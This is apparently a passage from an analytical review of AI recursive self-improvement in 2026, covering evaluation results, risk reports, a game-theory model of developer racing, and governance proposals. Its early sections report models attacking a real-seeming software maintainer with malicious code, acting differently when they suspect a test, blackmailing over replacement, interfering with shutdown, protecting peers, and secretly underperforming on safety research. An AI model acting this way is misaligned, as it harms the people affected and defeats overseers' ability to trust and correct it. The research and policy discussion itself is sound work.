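On replay, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what models said and what they did was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight or absent in the rest. Opus 5.5 did not attack.

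Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 new simulated challenges to see whether the incident was a fluke. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason models gave when they stopped short:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
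| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Given the last column, GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops when it can't open an account might continue once it becomes capable enough. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

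Better alignment training may explain only part of the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing in later Claude models, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from this awareness. The drop was smaller in Anthropic's own replica of the software package incident, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

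An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examined transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural audits. Signs that the model had recognised a test and let this affect a choice appeared in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic did not publish how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so nobody outside the company can adjust the audit results for it.

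GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite difficulty because it said in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, which was true. It might behave better with a real target, but the attacks were outside its instructions either way. Mythos 5 had wrongly said that it was in a simulation, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says that nothing is real.

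### METR's review of Anthropic's claim of low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the period up to 15 July, ten days before the AISI incident began. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in the previous report. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is also unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if both of those claims were wrong.

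In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument separately from the section on automated research. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

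The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

The agreement is based on the models' limited capability, which recursive self-improvement would remove. If Anthropic's models keep improving twice as fast as they used to, a claim of safety that depends on their weakness will stop being true sooner. Safety would then have to depend on alignment and monitoring, which METR does not think are yet adequate for that purpose.

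### Drive, role-play or narrow pursuit of a task

Models that blackmail an executive or attack a maintainer might have a lasting drive to survive or gain power. They might be playing a part that the scenario suggests, or pursuing the assigned task so narrowly that they treat people as obstacles.

A model with a lasting drive to protect itself should do so in many settings, even when this doesn't help with its task. The best evidence for such a drive is the blackmail over a replacement with the same goal. The models that protected their peers also did something their task did not require. But the Mythos 5 incidents show no sign of such a drive. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work for signs of internet access and found no other incidents as severe as its four. All four happened while a model was trying to solve a cybersecurity exercise.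 Palisade's shutdown results also varied so much with the wording of the prompt that any drive behind them would have to be rather weak.

If models are playing a part, their behaviour should change when the cues in the story change. This explains the blackmail scenario well, except that Opus 4 behaved better when it said it was in a test. It explains Mythos 5 less well, because that model kept attacking after 16 indications that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 could still have been playing a hacker in a game where everything within reach is a target, and Anthropic found that it stopped attacking when the evidence was unambiguous. But a model that keeps playing a part after being told that real people will get hurt is not much safer than one acting on a drive.

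If a model is narrowly pursuing its task, it should work around whatever is in its way, stop when the task is finished, and usually obey an instruction that clearly rules out a particular route. This explanation fits the shutdown tests, where clearer instructions greatly reduced the interference, but it fits Mythos 5 best. The model's bad arguments all favoured finishing the task, practical barriers were usually the reason when it stopped, and an explicit prohibition prevented the attack in 22 of 25 runs. Narrow task pursuit does not explain why models would protect their peers, or why GPT-6 Astra secretly did worse work on safety research.

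A cleaner test would let a model finish its task and then give it an easy way to protect itself from replacement. A model that resists replacement only to finish its task should ignore the opportunity, so taking it would suggest a lasting drive for self-preservation. Researchers could vary the story around the offer to see how much role-play contributes to the result.

The 2026 incidents most likely happened because the systems were narrowly pursuing their tasks. LeCun could fairly say that this confirms his view that machines have no natural urge to dominate, but Omohundro's argument doesn't require one. Mythos 5 deceived people simply because this might help it finish the task. The difference between a drive and a task also shrinks as tasks get longer. An agent that spends a day on a security exercise has a reason to keep running for that day, but an open-ended assignment to build better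 AI would give it a reason to keep running, and to seek more chips, for as long as the assignment lasted.

Nobody has tested an agent in that position. The models in these experiments had frozen weights and could not train a successor or alter a chip design. The replacements they faced existed only in a prompt. Anthropic's four incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work per run. The models' opponents were a fictional executive, a shutdown program and a software maintainer, not a government or the companies that supply their hardware.

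The results also apply to particular versions, and behavior can change greatly in the next version even when people are in charge of the redesign. For example, in the simulated challenges, attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but rose from 7% to 32% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

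## Why developers might start the process despite the risk

A developer that can't predict how its next model will behave may still go ahead, because waiting protects people much less if a competitor carries on, and the company could lose its business by waiting. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and wrote in a post that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Conitzer quotes the post and uses game theory to ask when such a gamble makes sense.

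### Conitzer's game

Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1 point, which the other player does not share. Each start also causes expected damage of r points to each player. Expected damage is the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing 15 points gives an r of 1.5.

Suppose the damage adds up, so that it is 2r if both players start. Starting then changes a player's own score by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. If both start, each scores 1 − 2r.

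- If r is below ½, both players start, and both end up better off than if neither had.
- If r is between ½ and 1, each player still does better by starting, but both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between people and AI in Salib and Goldstein's model.
- If r is above 1, starting hurts even the player who does it, so neither should start.

Now suppose the damage doesn't add up at all. Perhaps self-improving AI always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second start then makes nothing worse. These are the scores in three cases:

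| | r = 0.75, damage adds up | r = 1.5, damage adds up | r = 1.5, damage doesn't add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | −0.5 each | −2 each | −0.5 each |
| Only one starts | 0.25 for the starter, −0.75 for the other | −0.5 for the starter, −1.5 for the other | −0.5 for the starter, −1.5 for the other |
| Neither starts | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

In the last column, each player does best by copying the other. If the other player holds back, a player scores 0 by holding back and −0.5 by starting. If the other player starts, a player scores −1.5 by holding back and −0.5 by starting. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both start and one in which neither does.

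Conitzer compares the developers' situation to that of two neighbours sharing a house that may be so flammable that one candle could burn it down. Both like candles. Neither would light one if they lived there alone, but if the other is lighting candles anyway, going without doesn't protect the house. Conitzer thinks people could end up in this absurd position through habit. For example, the neighbours might always have used tiny candles until one day the shops had only large ones. AI developers have similarly got used to pushing ahead with weaker systems.

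He expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two versions. If so, the common argument that somebody else will start anyway works only if a second start adds less than 1 point of damage. At an r of 1.5, the second start would have to add less than two-thirds as much damage as the first, and at an r of 10, less than a tenth. Conitzer says most people at the FAR.AI event would have put r much higher than 1.5. A developer who agrees with them and starts anyway is assuming that its own project adds very little to the danger.

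The decision also depends on how much each player trusts the other not to start. When r is 1.5 and the damage isn't cumulative, holding back is the better choice as long as the other player is less than one-third likely to start. This condition is harder to meet with more competitors. If there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of starting, the chance that at least one does is about 41%.

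The most doubtful assumption is that both players suffer equally. That would be roughly true if AI killed everyone, but a company might bear only a small part of the damage from a lesser disaster, such as a huge cyberattack. If the total damage is 100 points and the company bears only half a point, it does better by starting the process. A law making developers pay for the harm they cause would change that calculation if the company survived to pay.

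The players may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one puts r at 0.5 and the other at 1.5, and a second start adds no further damage. The optimist starts whatever the other player does. The pessimist would rather nobody started but, given that the optimist will, does better by starting too. One confident developer could therefore draw more cautious ones into a race.

A company may also lose business when a rival succeeds, which Conitzer leaves out for simplicity. If that loss is half a point and the damage adds up, two players who both start are better off only when r is below ¼, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between ¼ and 1.

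### What researchers believe

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

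The most common concern, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. One professor expected human researchers to become the bottleneck, after which "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Both groups may be biased. Companies benefit from exaggerating what their systems will do, and they attract people who already believe in rapid progress. One participant said that raising the subject at a university could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

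The result is good evidence that some people who know the field are seriously concerned, but it doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers are. Most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part. They found participants partly by searching for papers using terms such as "intelligence explosion" and partly through personal contacts, so people already interested in the subject were more likely to be included. One author alone developed the categories for the analysis, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before progress at Anthropic and OpenAI sped up.

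Many participants expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. The abstract says 17 of the 25 held this view, but in the detailed results only half of the 20 who answered clearly did, and a fifth expected public release. Participants thought companies would want to protect their lead and save scarce compute for their own research. Secrecy makes Conitzer's game more dangerous because developers have to guess whether their rivals have started.

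Conitzer suggests defining a red line, a limit that nobody may cross without a major response, so that starting the process would be a clear decision. Participants disagreed about whether this would work. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the real danger, and a vague one is hard to enforce. The term "recursive self-improvement" is also ambiguous. According to the Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies use it for any contribution AI makes to improving models, and others only for fully autonomous improvement. A ban using the broad definition would outlaw work that has been routine for years, while one using the narrow definition might take effect too late. Almost all participants preferred measures that make companies' work more visible.

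### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold for automated research, but crossing it does not require the company to stop. Its stricter *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company changed its approach in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but will not promise to follow them alone.

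Anthropic allows itself to justify going ahead partly by comparing its own risks with those that other developers create anyway. This is close to the reasoning in Conitzer's game when damage isn't cumulative. If the comparison plays a major role in the justification, the risk report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake.

Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. But the firm promise applies only when delay would hurt the company least, and OpenAI's recent progress makes such a lead hard to establish.

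Anthropic's November announcement was about a doubling in the pace of progress. The company would also meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute in Anthropic's own example would grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. As in Cotra's calculation, software would have to improve about three times as fast to produce that doubling if hardware grew as before. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes treating AI that can speed up software progress threefold as very dangerous, and a twofold speed-up as an early warning. If Anthropic's doubling comes mainly from software, its threshold is therefore roughly at Forethought's danger level, above its early-warning level.

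Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the day before the announcement, Anthropic had said its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the announcement relied partly on forecasts. There is a good reason to act on forecasts, since Anthropic had admitted earlier that month that it once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't judge these forecasts, because Anthropic kept them out of METR's public assessment.

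At the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's alignment and outside review of its risk reports. These measures would allow self-improvement to continue under supervision, which could make it safer.

Anthropic has also said that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's 2 November filing, adds that the company was considering changing its policy to keep people in charge. A month later, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

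#### Money

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The company's commitments to buy compute also make stopping expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts them at $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter.

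Anthropic's planned share sale adds to the pressure. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people its work affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. They can legally choose safety over profit, but this duty doesn't specify when they should.

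### Campaigners and governments

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for AI developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) contrasts this with METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up. His call and the company's acceleration may be consistent, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everyone to stop but still start if the others won't stop.

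Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI, accuses Anthropic's executives of wearing "two faces". He and the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, signed a statement urging people to curb Anthropic's political influence and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists Steven Pinker among the other signatories. Pinker has dismissed stories about machines taking over, but someone could object to a company's power without believing them. Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for laws that make its competitors stop too. If Anthropic stopped without such laws, its competitors might continue.

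The institute also quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. If starting the process carried a 10% risk by itself, it would be worthwhile in Conitzer's game only if extinction were less than ten times as bad as the benefits were good, and few people would agree that it is. But Hubinger's figure covers AI from every developer, so Anthropic could argue that its own contribution is smaller. The institute has less support for its claim that "most experts" expect people to lose control. Field and colleagues found widespread concern in a selected group, but not agreement that people would lose control.

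People at the companies have helped write proposals for restraining them. The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as independent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio. Olson (2026) reported the paper's release on 28 September in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

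Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much research AI does, how fast models improve, who supervises the systems and what goes wrong. Existing rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to measure. Independent experts could test systems before a company uses them for its own research, or work inside the company permanently, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. Anthropic already has a voluntary version of this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it said it had given six METR employees access like that of its own staff. It also said it could not veto their reports but could make narrow redactions.

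Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could act on problems they detect by making safety measures a condition of further development, limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and preparing ways to pause particular research. They also want tools for checking whether companies and countries are keeping to an agreement. They warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except its favourite.

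These preparations would have to come first. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all the research, progress could become ten times faster within about 17 months, if historical returns persist and nothing else gets in the way. Their calculation sets λ to 1.4, but Ord's version of the growth equation limits it to 1. With λ at 1 and the same returns parameter, the speedup would take about 23 months, which is still little time to negotiate a treaty.

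Governments have so far relied mainly on persuasion. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

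An international agreement is the right kind of answer to a coordination problem, since each country has more reason to hold back if it expects the others to do so. But a promise to keep humans in control means little if people approve successor systems they can't understand, and a promise that nobody can verify gives rivals no reason to trust each other.

### Limits that would reach hardware

Two of Chan and colleagues' proposals act directly on hardware: closer oversight of data centres where AI does AI research, and arrangements with the operators for pausing that work. These measures would also cover software self-improvement, because every round of it has to run on chips somewhere. The relevant work is hard to identify, however, because an AI agent that writes training code may use the chips in much the same way as one that writes code for a customer. Inspectors would therefore need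 information from the developer as well as access to the building.

Governments could also limit how many AI chips a developer may buy or require chip factories to report large orders. Salib and Goldstein's emergency system for crippling chip production would go further.

Chipmaking is slow, which makes such limits easier to supervise. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip will have taken about 34 months from initial design to large-scale production. An inspector who came every three months would visit about eleven times before most of the chips arrived. On the same schedule, the inspector might visit only once during a large training run and could miss hundreds of changes to a harness. Fabs are also hard to hide, and they depend on suppliers in several countries, any of whom could report a violation.

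Early warning would change the players' incentives in Conitzer's game. A developer that can see a rival's new factory years before it opens can hold back and still have time to respond. With software, a rival could be several rounds of improvement ahead before anyone outside noticed, so a developer that fears falling behind has more reason to start first.

However, limits on new chips would leave existing ones running. According to Genewein and colleagues, better algorithms alone had been raising effective compute about threefold a year. Effective compute would therefore have kept growing considerably even if chip production had stopped completely, at least until researchers ran short of compute for experiments. Controls on chip factories could slow the two chip loops, but slowing the software loop would require control over data centres or inspectors inside the companies.
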